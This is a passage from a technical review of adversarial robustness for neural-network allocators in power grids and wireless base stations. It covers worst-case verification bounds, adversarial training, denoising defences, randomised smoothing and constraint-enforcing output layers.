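where pᵢ is the output of generator i and cᵢ is its cost per megawatt. Power must balance at every node, and each generator and line must stay within its own limits. The simplified "direct-current" version treats voltages as constant, which makes every formula linear. The full alternating-current version also includes voltages and reactive power, and its formulas contain products of variables.

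Venzke and colleagues introduced worst-case proofs for networks that solve the direct-current version. Their networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs, and each customer's demand varied independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each of seven test grids, they first recorded the largest violation in 100,000 sampled cases, including the training data. They then solved a mixed-integer program to find the worst violation anywhere in that demand range. The table gives the results in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid.

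| Nodes | Demand inputs | Generators, sampled | Generators, proved | Lines, sampled | Lines, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

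According to the paper's summary, the proved worst violations are up to ten times as large as the sampled ones. This is true of most of the table, but the ratio is 33 for the lines of the 118-node grid. On the 57-node grid, the proof showed that no demand in the range could overload a line.

Ordinary accuracy figures were a poor guide to the worst violation. On the 118-node grid, the networks' outputs were off by an average of 0.31 per cent of each generator's range, and the largest generator violation in a typical test case was about 8 megawatts. The worst-case violation was 998 megawatts, or 23.5 per cent of the grid's maximum demand.

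For generators, the ratio of proved to sampled violations rises steadily with the number of demand inputs, from 1.1 with 3 inputs to 7.7 with 199. This is probably because random samples with many inputs rarely come near the extremes. If 99 equal demands vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent, their total has a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points around 80 per cent. Nearly all of 100,000 samples would have a total between 75 and 85 per cent, but an attacker could push every demand to 100 per cent.

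The worst cases lay at the edge of the range of demand. Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks but narrowed the range for the proof to between 68 and 92 per cent of maximum demand. On the three grids they tested this way, every worst violation fell to less than a fifth of its original value. They therefore suggest training a network on a wider range of demand than it will handle in use. Parker similarly found that many harmful inputs set generator voltages close to the lowest permitted value.

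In about half of the networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the generator that covers any difference between total demand and the other generators' output. An operator could reduce the risk by leaving that generator more spare capacity.

The proofs took about five minutes per network on a laptop, partly because Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of every ReLU that was always on or always off in the 100,000 cases. This removed 57 per cent of the yes-or-no variables on average. But an untested input could switch one of these units, and the program would then leave out that input or miscalculate its result. Venzke and colleagues call their bounds exact, which is true only if each fixed unit keeps its state over the whole input range. Bound propagation could check whether it does.

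### Putting the worst case into training

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) extended the proofs to alternating-current grids with 57 to 793 nodes. They also used the bounds during training to make the neural networks safer and easier to verify.

Two designs were compared, a power model and a voltage model. The power model outputs each generator's power and voltage, and a conventional solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. Bound propagation can't pass through that solver, so the proofs cover only the model's own outputs. The voltage model outputs the voltage at every node. Direct formulas then give the line currents and the generators' active and reactive power, so bound propagation can cover the limits on all of these quantities.

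Those formulas contain products, which aren't linear. If x is at least x_L and y is at least y_L, then (x − x_L)(y − y_L) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ x_L · y + y_L · x − x_L · y_L

The right-hand side is a linear lower bound on the product of x and y. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, and all four are tighter when the ranges of x and y are narrower.

An ordinary training penalty applies only to violations in the training cases. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty on the bound for the whole demand range:

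training score = ordinary score + Λ · (sum, over the types of limit, of the average proved violation)

The weight Λ sets the strength of the penalty. CROWN computes the bound with simple arithmetic, so the training software can compute how each network parameter affects the bound. For the voltage model, the penalty on voltages and line currents starts after 50 rounds of training and the penalty on generators after 300. By then the ranges of voltage and current are narrower, which makes the bounds on their products tighter.

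After training, they used the slower methods with splitting to find the smallest violation bound they could prove. The software tries to prove that the violation stays within a threshold, then lowers the threshold if it succeeds and raises it if the proof fails or runs out of time. The next table shows the results for the voltage model's active power limits, in per unit.

| Nodes | Without penalty: found in tests | Without penalty: proved | With penalty: found in tests | With penalty: proved |
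|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

Without the penalty, the upper bounds on the worst violation were too loose to be useful. The bound for the 793-node grid was 3,820, which is 382,000 megawatts if one unit is 100 megawatts, or 29 times the grid's entire nominal demand. The penalty lowered that bound to 4.66, but the worst violation didn't necessarily shrink 800-fold. The largest violation found in tests, which is a lower bound on the worst one, hardly changed on this grid (from 0.75 to 0.76) and rose on the two smallest. The penalty certainly made the network easier to verify, but we can't tell from these figures how much safer it became.

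The bounds on other limits fell too. For line currents, the voltage model's bound fell to zero on the 57-node grid and by a factor of 7 to 18 on the others. On the 793-node grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35 per unit, which is still too loose for practical use because, with a lower limit of 0.94, as in Parker's grid, it would allow a voltage of 0.59. For the power model, the bound on active power fell by 45 to 89 per cent. The paper's stated reduction is "at least 55%", apparently because about 55 per cent of the bound remained on two grids.

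To see how loose the bounds were, Giraud and colleagues narrowed the demand range towards a single point. The bounds for the power model fell almost to zero, but those for the voltage model stayed large. They attribute this to the method's difficulty with the nonlinear formulas. At a single point, running the model once gives the exact violation, so this test can distinguish a loose bound from a dangerous network with little computation.

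The penalty uses the average violation over all limits of one type, so it can leave a few limits with much higher bounds than the rest. On the 118-node grid, more than 70 per cent of the bounds on generators were below 0.5 per cent of the generator's capacity, but one was 10.8 per cent.

The penalty also increased the training time of the voltage model for the largest grid from 20 hours to 28. On the same grid, the power that the model delivered to individual customers matched their demand less well. The average match fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power. The paper describes its proofs as covering all operational constraints, but they don't include the rule that power must balance at nodes without a generator. A network could therefore have small proved violations and still leave some customers without enough power.

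### What a proof over a whole range covers

Venzke, Giraud and their colleagues proved bounds on the worst violation for every demand in a wide operating range, whereas most attacks make a small change to one input. If a limit is fixed and applies to a quantity that depends only on the network's output, a bound over the range also covers any false report within that range, however large a perturbation ε allows.

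The proofs don't cover limits that depend on the true state. In both studies, the same demand figures are both the network's input and the demand the grid must meet, so the proofs assume that the reported demand is accurate. Suppose the generator that makes up any difference between supply and demand is rated at 200 megawatts, and a proof shows that it never has to supply more than 210. If an attacker lowers the reported demand by 50 megawatts, the other generators produce too little for the true demand, and this generator may have to supply 260.

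A proof against false reports would treat the true state x and the reported state x′ as separate variables:

maximise gᵢ(f(x′), x) subject to x and x′ in the range, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In the direct-current problem, this adds no yes-or-no variables if ε limits the change to each demand separately, because the network still processes only x′. Neither study reports such a bound.

A bound over the whole range can also greatly overstate the danger from a small attack. If the worst case occurs only when every customer is at maximum demand, an attacker who can change each report by 1 per cent can't create it on an ordinary day. A proof limited to small changes around one state would give a smaller bound on that day, but the operator would need a new proof whenever the state changed.

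A yearly competition between verification tools includes questions of this local type. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set based on alternating-current power flow. Each question starts from a demand with a known feasible solution and allows small changes to that demand. The tool must determine whether any allowed change makes the network break a limit on power balance, line flow, generator output or voltage by more than a given tolerance. The voltage and flow formulas contain sines and cosines, so the designers built these formulas into the network as extra layers.

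The designers chose the size of the changes and the tolerance so that a simple projected gradient attack would find no violation. The questions are therefore useful for comparing tools, but the share answered "safe" doesn't show how often such networks break limits. Also, a feasible solution is known only for the starting demand, so a violation at a changed demand wouldn't by itself prove that the network is at fault.

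### Scale and reliability in 2026

The best tools in the 2026 competition combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. They can handle some very large networks. One set of questions involves an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although in some of those questions only a single pixel varies. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify when every input varies. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the winning tool ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The rate for one of the six was 14 per cent.

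Among the studies that examine violations of grid limits, Giraud and colleagues use the largest grid, with 793 nodes. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tested mixed-integer verification on direct-current grids with up to 1,354 nodes, allowing six hours per problem. It bounded how much more a neural network's solution could cost than the best one, but not how far the solution could break a limit.

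Errors in the verification software can also undermine a proof. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Rounding is another problem, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. The organisers put counterexamples that broke a rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category, and didn't use them to overrule another tool's proof of safety. An allocator that uses its whole limit has no margin for such differences, so an operator who relies on a proof should set the limit in the proof slightly below the real one.

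## Does training on attacked inputs protect the limits?

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the data from which a network learns. On the base-station networks it cut the violation rate under the strongest attacks from between 48 and 96 per cent to 25 per cent or less, though without any guarantee. Mądry and colleagues wrote the method as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

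Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct answer at the true state x. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the training program alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error on the attacked inputs.

Manoj and colleagues present their defence of the base-station networks using this formula with one loss, but their procedure uses two losses. The attack raises the total power, while the training reduces the error in copying the solver. They couldn't have used total power for both, because a network trained to minimise it would learn to transmit nothing. The training therefore has no term that penalises a breach of the cap. It only teaches the network to give the solver's answer for the true positions when the positions it receives are slightly wrong.

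Training on attacked inputs can protect the cap by making total power respond less to the inputs or by keeping it further below 500 milliwatts. As in the earlier four-input example, halving the response and doubling the margin both double the ε that an attacker needs, so an operator can't tell from violation rates which change has happened. The difference matters because a larger margin leaves power unused, and a weaker response makes the allocation less suited to where the phones are.

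### Retraining the base-station networks

For each cell, Manoj and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on 329,000 arrangements of phones and the solver's answers.
2. Attack this network on every one of those arrangements with projected gradient descent, and pair each shifted arrangement with the solver's answer for the original positions.
3. Train a new network on the shifted arrangements.
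4. Stop when the error on a separate set of attacked arrangements no longer falls, because a network that fits its attacked training data too closely becomes less robust on new data.
5. Attack the new network on the 500 test arrangements.

The next table gives violation rates before and after retraining. Where the rate after retraining is a range, it covers the two multi-step attacks, projected gradient descent and its variant with momentum.

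| Network | Precoding | ε (metres) | Attack, before | Attack, after | Random, before | Random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 58% | at most 13% | under 5% | 0% |
| Large | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 91% | 20–25% | 18% | 0% |
| Small | MR | 0.3 | 48% | under 1.5% | under 2% | 0% |
| Large | MR | 0.3 | 96% | 12–18% | 15% | 0% |

Smaller shifts rarely succeeded after retraining. At ε = 0.1, the success rate under M-MMSE was below 3 per cent for both networks, and at ε = 0.2, the rate for the large network under MR stayed below 3.5 per cent.

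The most useful result for an operator who doesn't expect an attack may be that random shifts no longer cause breaches after retraining. The original large network probably exceeded the cap in normal use too, but the retrained one apparently doesn't, at least on arrangements like those in the test.

The paper calls the attacks on the retrained networks white-box, which implies that they used the new networks' gradients. If the researchers had instead reused shifts computed for the old networks, the low success rates would be weak evidence of protection against an informed attacker. The results are consistent with attacks that used the new gradients. On the large network under M-MMSE, the single-step attack succeeded in 8 per cent of cases and the multi-step attacks in 20 to 25, whereas the single-step attack had done best in the earlier tests with borrowed shifts under the same precoding.

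Testing the retrained network with the single-step attack alone would have missed more than half of the breaches. A stronger search might find more than 25 per cent, because projected gradient descent started only from the true positions and took 40 steps of one centimetre. At ε = 0.3, it needs 30 of those steps to reach the edge of the permitted range, which leaves only 10 for correcting its direction.

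### Attacks made once and never renewed

Manoj and colleagues generated the training attacks once, against the original network. The new network is therefore trained on shifted arrangements for which the original network's total was too high. Its own weak points may be different, and the training includes no attacks aimed at them. This could explain part of the remaining 12 to 25 per cent on the large network. Generating new attacks as the network changes might lower those rates but would require many more attacks during training. The paper doesn't compare the two methods.

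It is also not obvious why training on old weak points should help so much. One possible reason is the training score. Sanguinetti and colleagues trained the original networks on relative squared error, which favours low guesses when the right answer is uncertain. Suppose that, from the network's inputs, a phone's correct power is equally likely to be 80 or 120 milliwatts. The guess with the lowest expected relative squared error is 92.3 milliwatts, below the average of 100. Five such phones would get 461.5 milliwatts in total, a margin of nearly 40. If Manoj and colleagues kept this score, then anything that makes the network less certain, including shifted inputs and an early stop, would have widened the margin as a side effect. The same effect could help explain why the small network, which copies the solver less closely, was harder to break to begin with.

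Manoj and colleagues saw no loss of performance on unaltered inputs. This doesn't rule out a larger margin, because a modest margin lowers data rates only slightly. If every base station cuts every power by 5 per cent, the signals and the interference fall together, and each phone's data rate drops by at most log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits per second per hertz. Across all 20 phones, the drop is at most 1.5, out of a combined rate of about 50. The power totals on unaltered inputs, before and after retraining, would show whether the margin grew.

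The small loss of performance on unattacked inputs also depends on ε being small. Adversarial training trains the network to give the same answer everywhere within ε of the true state, which does little harm if the best answer hardly changes over that distance. Moving a phone by 40 centimetres barely alters the best division of power. By contrast, the simulated robots that Liu and colleagues trained under attack lost 11 to 49 per cent of their reward when nobody attacked them.

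For power grids, Parker suggests the simpler change of adding more training cases with voltages near the lower limit. This wouldn't require an attack during training, but it would only help with weak points the designer can already locate. Giraud and colleagues instead penalised a proved bound on the violation, which covers inputs that no attack has found.

### Cleaning the input before the network sees it

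Manoj and colleagues chose adversarial training partly because other researchers had defeated most alternatives, including defences that process the input first. Sahay and colleagues nevertheless built such a defence for the same problem, placing a denoising autoencoder in front of the allocator. This network is trained to restore the true positions from shifted ones. It compresses the 40 coordinates to 32 numbers and then to 16, then expands them back to 32 and finally 40.

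The autoencoder was trained on all 329,000 training arrangements, both unaltered and after ten steps of projected gradient descent against the allocator. It learned to turn each attacked arrangement back into the original and to return each unaltered one unchanged. The allocator needs no retraining. The autoencoder adds 0.87 milliseconds to the 1.25 milliseconds the allocator takes.

Sahay and colleagues shifted the phones' positions much further than Manoj and colleagues did. They measure the shifts in standard deviations of the positions, each about 145 metres. Their strongest attack took ten steps of 0.1, which can move a phone by 206 metres in a cell 250 metres wide. Under MR precoding, this attack broke the cap in nearly 100 per cent of cases on an undefended network and in about 10 per cent with the autoencoder. Against the single-step attack, the autoencoder cut the rate of violations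 on one network from 60 to 10 per cent, although the only attacks in its training were multi-step.

In the same comparison, adversarially trained networks failed in nearly 100 per cent of cases under the strongest attack. This is consistent with the earlier success at 28 to 42 centimetres, because a network that gave the same answer wherever a phone stood within 200 metres would have to ignore the phone's position almost completely.

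Without an attack, the autoencoder had mixed effects. The large network in this table has the same design as the one Manoj and colleagues attacked, and the medium network is new.

| Network | Precoding | Clean violation rate, no defence | Clean violation rate, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | M-MMSE | 5.3% | 14.6% |
| Medium | MR | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Large | M-MMSE | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Large | MR | 6.0% | 2.7% |

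Even without an attack, the undefended networks sometimes exceed the cap. Under M-MMSE, the autoencoder more than doubled how often this happened, although the paper describes performance on clean inputs as roughly unchanged. On the large network, an attack with shifts of up to 103 metres broke the cap in 99.3 per cent of cases without the defence and 24.0 per cent with it. The rate with the defence is only 3.4 points higher than when there is no attack, so most of the remaining breaches would happen anyway.

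The attacker in these tests never knew about the autoencoder. In the stronger attack, they had the allocator's parameters but computed the shifts as if the positions went straight into it. In the weaker attack, they had only a substitute for the allocator. Sahay and colleagues excluded an attacker who knows both the allocator and the autoencoder, arguing that outsiders rarely know every processing step in a base station. That may be true of most attackers, but the defence then depends partly on secrecy. An attacker who can obtain or imitate the allocator could also train an autoencoder, since the method and the code are public.

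Such an attacker would have little extra work to do. All the autoencoder's layers are linear, so together they amount to multiplying the positions by one matrix A and adding a constant. The gradient of the total with respect to the reported positions is then

Aᵀ · (gradient of the total with respect to the restored positions)

which takes one more matrix multiplication. Correcting the same omission was enough to defeat one of the image defences that Pintor and colleagues re-tested. The autoencoder might hold up better, but until someone runs the attack through both parts, 10 per cent is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

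The linear layers raise another doubt, because a linear map that passes through 16 numbers can't carry 40 independent ones. If the phones are scattered independently and evenly over their cells, the best such map loses 60 per cent of the variation in their positions, a typical error of about 56 metres in each coordinate. The allocator would then receive inaccurate positions and might stay under the cap because of that inaccuracy. A plot in the paper shows restored positions much closer to the originals than the attacked positions are, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation unless the phones' positions are related in some way. Sahay and colleagues report only how often the total exceeds the cap. Data rates would show whether the phones still get suitable shares.

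*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a denoiser, in this case to protect a network that selects the direction of a radio beam, and trains the two together at the end. The training attacks again use the gradient of the base station's network without the denoiser, so they don't account for the denoiser. Selecting a beam is a classification task, so the study doesn't test any limit on a resource.

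### Training for unfamiliar conditions

Training on attacked inputs can also prepare an allocator for conditions that no attacker chose. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Training*, trained allocators on one kind of radio channel and tested them on others. Their simulated base station has 16 antennas and serves four users. The allocator sets the weights that shape the transmitted signals to maximize the combined data rate. Total power is fixed, and every user must get at least 1 bit per second per hertz.

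The power limit doesn't depend on the channels, so a projection step enforces it. The minimum rates do depend on them, and here a second network comes in. This multiplier network looks at the channels x and sets a price λᵢ(x) for each limit i. Training uses the score

F(x, f(x)) + Σ λᵢ(x) · gᵢ(f(x), x)

where F is the negative of the combined data rate and gᵢ is the user's shortfall, positive if the limit is broken. The allocator's parameters move to lower this score, and the multiplier network's parameters move to raise it. Whenever a user falls short, the price for that kind of situation goes up, until the allocator does better by meeting the limit. An ordinary penalty has one weight for all situations, while these prices can be high on difficult channels and low on easy ones.

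To find useful training cases, Liu and Yang couldn't simply search for channels with a low data rate, because weak channels give any allocator a low rate. They searched for the largest gap between the network's result and the best possible one. Computing the best result for every candidate would need the slow solver. They avoided this with the envelope theorem, which gives the slope of the best result from the prices alone. The search then moves the channels in the direction

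(∂F/∂y)(∂f/∂x) − Σ λᵢ(x) · ∂gᵢ/∂x

where y is the allocation. The first term measures how much the objective suffers because the network changes its allocation. The second corrects for limits that become harder or easier to meet as the channels change. Each training batch goes through five rounds of this search, and the network learns from the new channels after every round. Unlike Manoj and colleagues, Liu and Yang therefore renew the attacks throughout. Training costs six times as much as without them, but the finished network runs at the same speed.

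All the training channels came from a model with many reflected signals and no direct path. On new channels of this type, networks broke a minimum rate in about 0.3 per cent of cases, whether or not they were trained with the search. On channels with a strong direct path, training with the search lowered the violation rate by 4.9 percentage points for one type of network and raised its average data rate by 4.7 per cent of the solver's. These are probably almost the same gain, because the average counts the rate as zero whenever a limit is broken. The solver met every limit in both tests, so the limits that the networks broke could have been met.

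The gain in average data rate was larger, up to about 20 per cent of the solver's rate, on channels with strong correlation between users or antennas. Liu and Yang dropped the minimum-rate limits on the study's most realistic channels, which came from a telecoms standard for city networks, because differences in distance between users made the limits hard to satisfy. The results on those channels therefore provide no evidence about the minimum rates.

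Liu and Yang did not test an attacker. Their search changes the channels themselves, and the allocator receives correct information about them. In the earlier notation, they check g(f(x′), x′), whereas an attacker who falsifies the report causes g(f(x′), x). The search also targeted low data rates, not limit violations. The violation rate fell anyway, which the paper attributes to the link between the users' individual rates and the combined rate. Where using more of a resource improves the objective, as with a spending cap, improving the objective would instead push the allocator toward violating the limit.

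The paper suggests that designers who also want to protect the limits add max(0, gᵢ) to the search target. As with the attacks described earlier, this term has no gradient until a limit is broken, so gᵢ itself would guide the search better.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing makes any trained network less sensitive by averaging its answers. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and uses the mean:

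h(x) = E[ f(x + e) ], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

As *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out, this requires no retraining. It also permits a proof, because a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was. Most research on smoothing concerns classifiers, but Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive a guarantee for a network that outputs a number. If the network's answers over the noisy copies have variance C, the average can't move by more than t as long as the input moves by less than

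R = σ · √( ln(1 + t²/C) )

Suppose the number is the base station's total power and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the total varies by about 2 milliwatts over the noisy copies, then C = 4, and a margin of 5 milliwatts gives R = 0.5 × √(ln 7.25) = 0.70 metres. But R is a straight-line distance over all 40 coordinates. An attacker who shifts each coordinate by ε covers a distance of √40 × ε, or 6.3ε, so the guarantee holds only for ε up to about 0.11, a little more than the smallest shifts Manoj and colleagues tested.

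Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also measuring the gradient of the average. If the total in this example were exactly linear, a variance of 4 would correspond to a gradient of length 4 milliwatts per metre. A rise of 5 milliwatts would then need a shift of 5 / 4 = 1.25 metres, which matches the result of their second formula. They tested the method on estimating the rotation of handwritten-digit images, where it gave larger radii than an earlier smoothing method. An allocator would be harder because it has several outputs that must satisfy a limit together.

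Averaging works for a cap on a total, because the average of allocations that meet the cap also meets it. Some newer methods use the median instead, which ignores extreme answers. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses it to compute certified lower and upper bounds on an image-quality score. But when there are several outputs, taking the median of each can break the cap. Suppose the cap is 500 milliwatts, and the allocations to three phones computed from three noisy copies of the input are (250, 250, 0), (250, 0, 250) and (0, 250, 250). Each phone's median is 250, so the combined allocation is 750 milliwatts, which exceeds the cap.

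An average can also fall between two good answers and match neither, as in the toy problem of Sun and colleagues. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into groups and trims outlying values before averaging. It proves a lower bound on the probability that the final output stays in a chosen region. If that region were the set of feasible allocations, the bound would limit the violation rate for small input changes.

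A designer might also want to discard noisy copies that look invalid. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can make the guarantee false. Their examples are classifiers. If a designer discards nine out of ten copies and 90 per cent of the rest agree on an answer, the usual formula uses 90 per cent as the level of agreement, although only 9 per cent of all copies support that answer. In one worked case, the answer should have been stable up to a distance of 0.19 according to the formula, but it changed at 0.10. The formula stays valid if the retained inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A designer could meet this condition by keeping only copies in which every phone lies inside its own square cell, but generally not by keeping only copies whose allocation respects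 the power cap. Khilji and colleagues also show that correcting each allocation after adding the noise is safe.

At 1.25 milliseconds per run, smoothing with a thousand noisy copies would take more than a second if they were processed one after another, which is too slow for a base station unless it runs them in parallel. More noise extends the guarantee if the variance stays the same, but it also makes the allocation less responsive to where the phones are. For a fixed cap, the guarantee may add little. With it, an operator knows before installation that no small false report can push a tested arrangement over 500 milliwatts, but once the system is running, a controller can check whether any allocation exceeds the cap by adding up five numbers.

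## Does forcing every output inside the limits solve the problem?

An engineer can enforce a fixed cap with one line of code that multiplies every share by the cap divided by the total whenever the total exceeds the cap. In the earlier four-input example, an attack raised the total to 10.1 units against a cap of 10. Multiplying by 10/10.1 brings the total back to 10 and reduces each user's share by 1 per cent. The attacker can't interfere with this step, because it uses only the finished allocation and a constant. With this line in place, the 96 per cent violation rate that Manoj and colleagues measured on one base-station network would have been zero.

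Forcing every output inside the limits prevents violations of a fixed cap on something the controller sets directly, and this is a serious objection to studying violation attacks. But many limits depend on the true state, which the controller may not know, and an attacker can also do harm without breaking any limit.

Suppose two users should get 5 units each, and false input makes the allocator give 9 to one and 1 to the other. The total is still 10, so rescaling changes nothing, and the second user loses 80 per cent of their share. If the operator has promised each user at least 3 units, this allocation also breaks a limit that rescaling doesn't enforce.

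When there are two limits, rescaling an output to meet one can violate the other. An output of 7.5 and 3.1 gives both users their minimum but exceeds the cap of 10 by 0.6. Scaling it down to a total of 10 leaves the second user with 2.92, which is below that user's minimum of 3. An allocation of 7 and 3 would satisfy both limits, but finding it takes a method that considers them together.

### Rescaling in the base stations

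Manoj and colleagues tested rescaling in 2022 against their quality attack, which lowers the total power. The attack cut the phones' median combined data rate by about 5 bits per second per hertz (bit/s/Hz). The share of cases that reached 50 bit/s/Hz fell from half to 20 per cent under the single-step attack and to 18 per cent under projected gradient descent. With both adversarial training and rescaling, the single-step attack lowered the median by only about 1 bit/s/Hz.

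Their formula for rescaling is

new power = network's power × (solver's total / network's total)

The formula scales the powers to match the total in the solver's best answer, not the cap. When the attacker lowers the network's total to, say, 400 milliwatts, the formula scales the powers back up, while code that acts only above 500 milliwatts does nothing. But a base station doesn't have the solver's answer, because it uses the network to avoid computing it. The formula is therefore usable in practice only if the best total is known in advance, for example if it is always 500 milliwatts.

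Manoj and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on rescaling. One is that it applies only to problems like this one. A network that classifies radio signals, for example, has no total to rescale. That justifies looking for more general defences, but it gives an operator no reason to leave rescaling out.

The other, stronger reason is that rescaling only partly makes up for the attack. As calculated earlier, scaling every power by a fraction s lowers each phone's data rate by at most log₂(1/s). For 20 phones to lose a total of 5 bits per second per hertz from scaling alone, the powers would have to fall by at least 16 per cent. If they fell by less, the attack must also have changed how the network divides the power, which restoring the total doesn't correct.

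It is unclear how much rescaling contributes on its own. The paper plots the result for rescaling without adversarial training but describes it only as a partial improvement. The attacker also did not account for the defence. An attacker who knew that the base station would restore the total would gain nothing by lowering it, and would instead try to distort how it is divided. Such an attacker could therefore cause at least the reported loss of 1.

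### Building the limits into the allocator

A designer can choose an output formula that can't exceed the cap. For the base station, the network could output six unrestricted numbers, z₀ to z₅, and the software could compute each phone's power as

pᵢ = 500 · s(z₀) · exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₅))

where s is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The five fractions add up to 1, so the total can't exceed 500 milliwatts, whatever the network outputs. The satellite's power formula works in a similar way.

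Yes-or-no choices need a different design. In a problem from *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, the allocator must choose items without exceeding a weight limit. The network gives each item a score, and the software adds items in order of score until it reaches the limit. False input can change which items the software picks, but it can't push their total weight over the limit as long as the software has the correct weights.

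Enforcement also has to be the last step. If four phones get 99.5 milliwatts each and one gets 102, the total is 500. If the transmitter then rounds each power to the nearest whole milliwatt, with halves rounded up, the total becomes 502.

Simple output formulas exist only for simple limits. For other limits, a designer can let the network output anything and then repair the result. The table shows three ways to repair an output of 9 and 5 units when the total is capped at 10.

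| Repair | Calculation | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Multiply both by 10/14 | 6.43 | 3.57 |
| Projection (nearest feasible allocation) | Subtract 2 from each | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Shrinking towards a fixed feasible point, here (4, 4) | Move in a straight line until the total is 10 | 5.67 | 4.33 |

All three results meet the cap, but the second user gets 44 per cent more with the last repair than with projection. The choice of repair therefore affects how much damage a quality attack can do. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) points out that less is known about how close such designs come to the best answer when the repair changes the network's output a lot. An attacker can create this situation by pushing the raw output far outside the limits.

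For a single linear limit a·y ≤ b, projection takes one formula:

y = y_raw − a · max(0, a·y_raw − b) / ‖a‖²

In the table, a is (1, 1) and b is 10. The excess is 4 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 from each user's allocation. HardNet, a design described in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), uses a closed formula of this type as the network's last layer. The limits can change with the input, and a large enough network with this layer can still approximate any function that respects them.

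When there are many limits, correcting a violation of one can violate another, so the repair usually has to work in rounds. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) separates the limits into equations and simple ranges, because projecting onto either group alone is easy. It alternates between the two groups, using a rule that converges to the nearest allocation that satisfies both. During training, gradients pass back through the repair, so the network learns to produce raw outputs that give good allocations once repaired.

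They compared this design with DC3, a 2021 method in which the network predicts some of the quantities and the software calculates the rest from the equations. The software then takes gradient steps that reduce any remaining violations while keeping the equations satisfied.

The comparison used 1,024 test problems of each size. The small problems had 100 quantities to choose, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. An answer counted as good if it broke no limit by more than 0.001 and its cost was within 5 per cent of the solver's. Πnet met both standards on the vast majority of problems after 50 rounds of training. DC3 trained for 1,000 rounds, but its violations and costs on the large problems were too high for practical use. Once trained, DC3 was slightly faster than Πnet, and both were much faster than the solver. A version of Πnet that used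 a general-purpose solver for the projection took about 14 hours to train on the large problems.

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with such repair steps as trustworthy by design. The description is fair if the repair always finishes and the limits in the software match the real ones, but an attacker can try to undermine both conditions.

### Non-convex limits and unfinished repairs

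Projection onto a fixed convex set (one without gaps or dents) never moves two outputs further apart:

‖Π(a) − Π(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖

where Π(a) is the repaired version of output a. If an attack shifts the raw output by 1 unit, the repaired allocation moves by at most 1 unit, so the repair doesn't amplify the attack.

Non-convex limits don't have this property. Suppose a generator must either be off or run at between 40 and 100 megawatts. The nearest permitted value to 21 is 40, and the nearest to 19 is 0. An attacker who lowers the raw output from 21 to 19 megawatts therefore lowers the generator's output from 40 to 0.

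Non-convex limits are also harder to enforce. Πnet handles only convex limits, so it can't handle the full alternating-current power-flow problem. *ENFORCE* (2025) found only two earlier methods, one of them DC3, that aim to enforce nonlinear equations and inequalities involving both a network's input and its output. The newer *HardNet++* can bring violations of nonlinear limits below any chosen tolerance, but only under certain regularity conditions. In a simulated control problem, it kept closely to the limits without making the solutions worse. That result is good evidence for typical inputs, but an attacker would look for inputs where the conditions fail.

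A repair that works in rounds can also stop too early. Πnet runs a fixed number of rounds, after which its output satisfies the equations exactly but the inequalities only approximately. Suppose each round removes a fifth of the remaining violation. Ten rounds then leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the original violation. A raw output 1 megawatt over the limit would end up 0.11 megawatts over, which may be harmless, but if an attacker pushed the raw output 15 megawatts over, 1.6 megawatts would remain.

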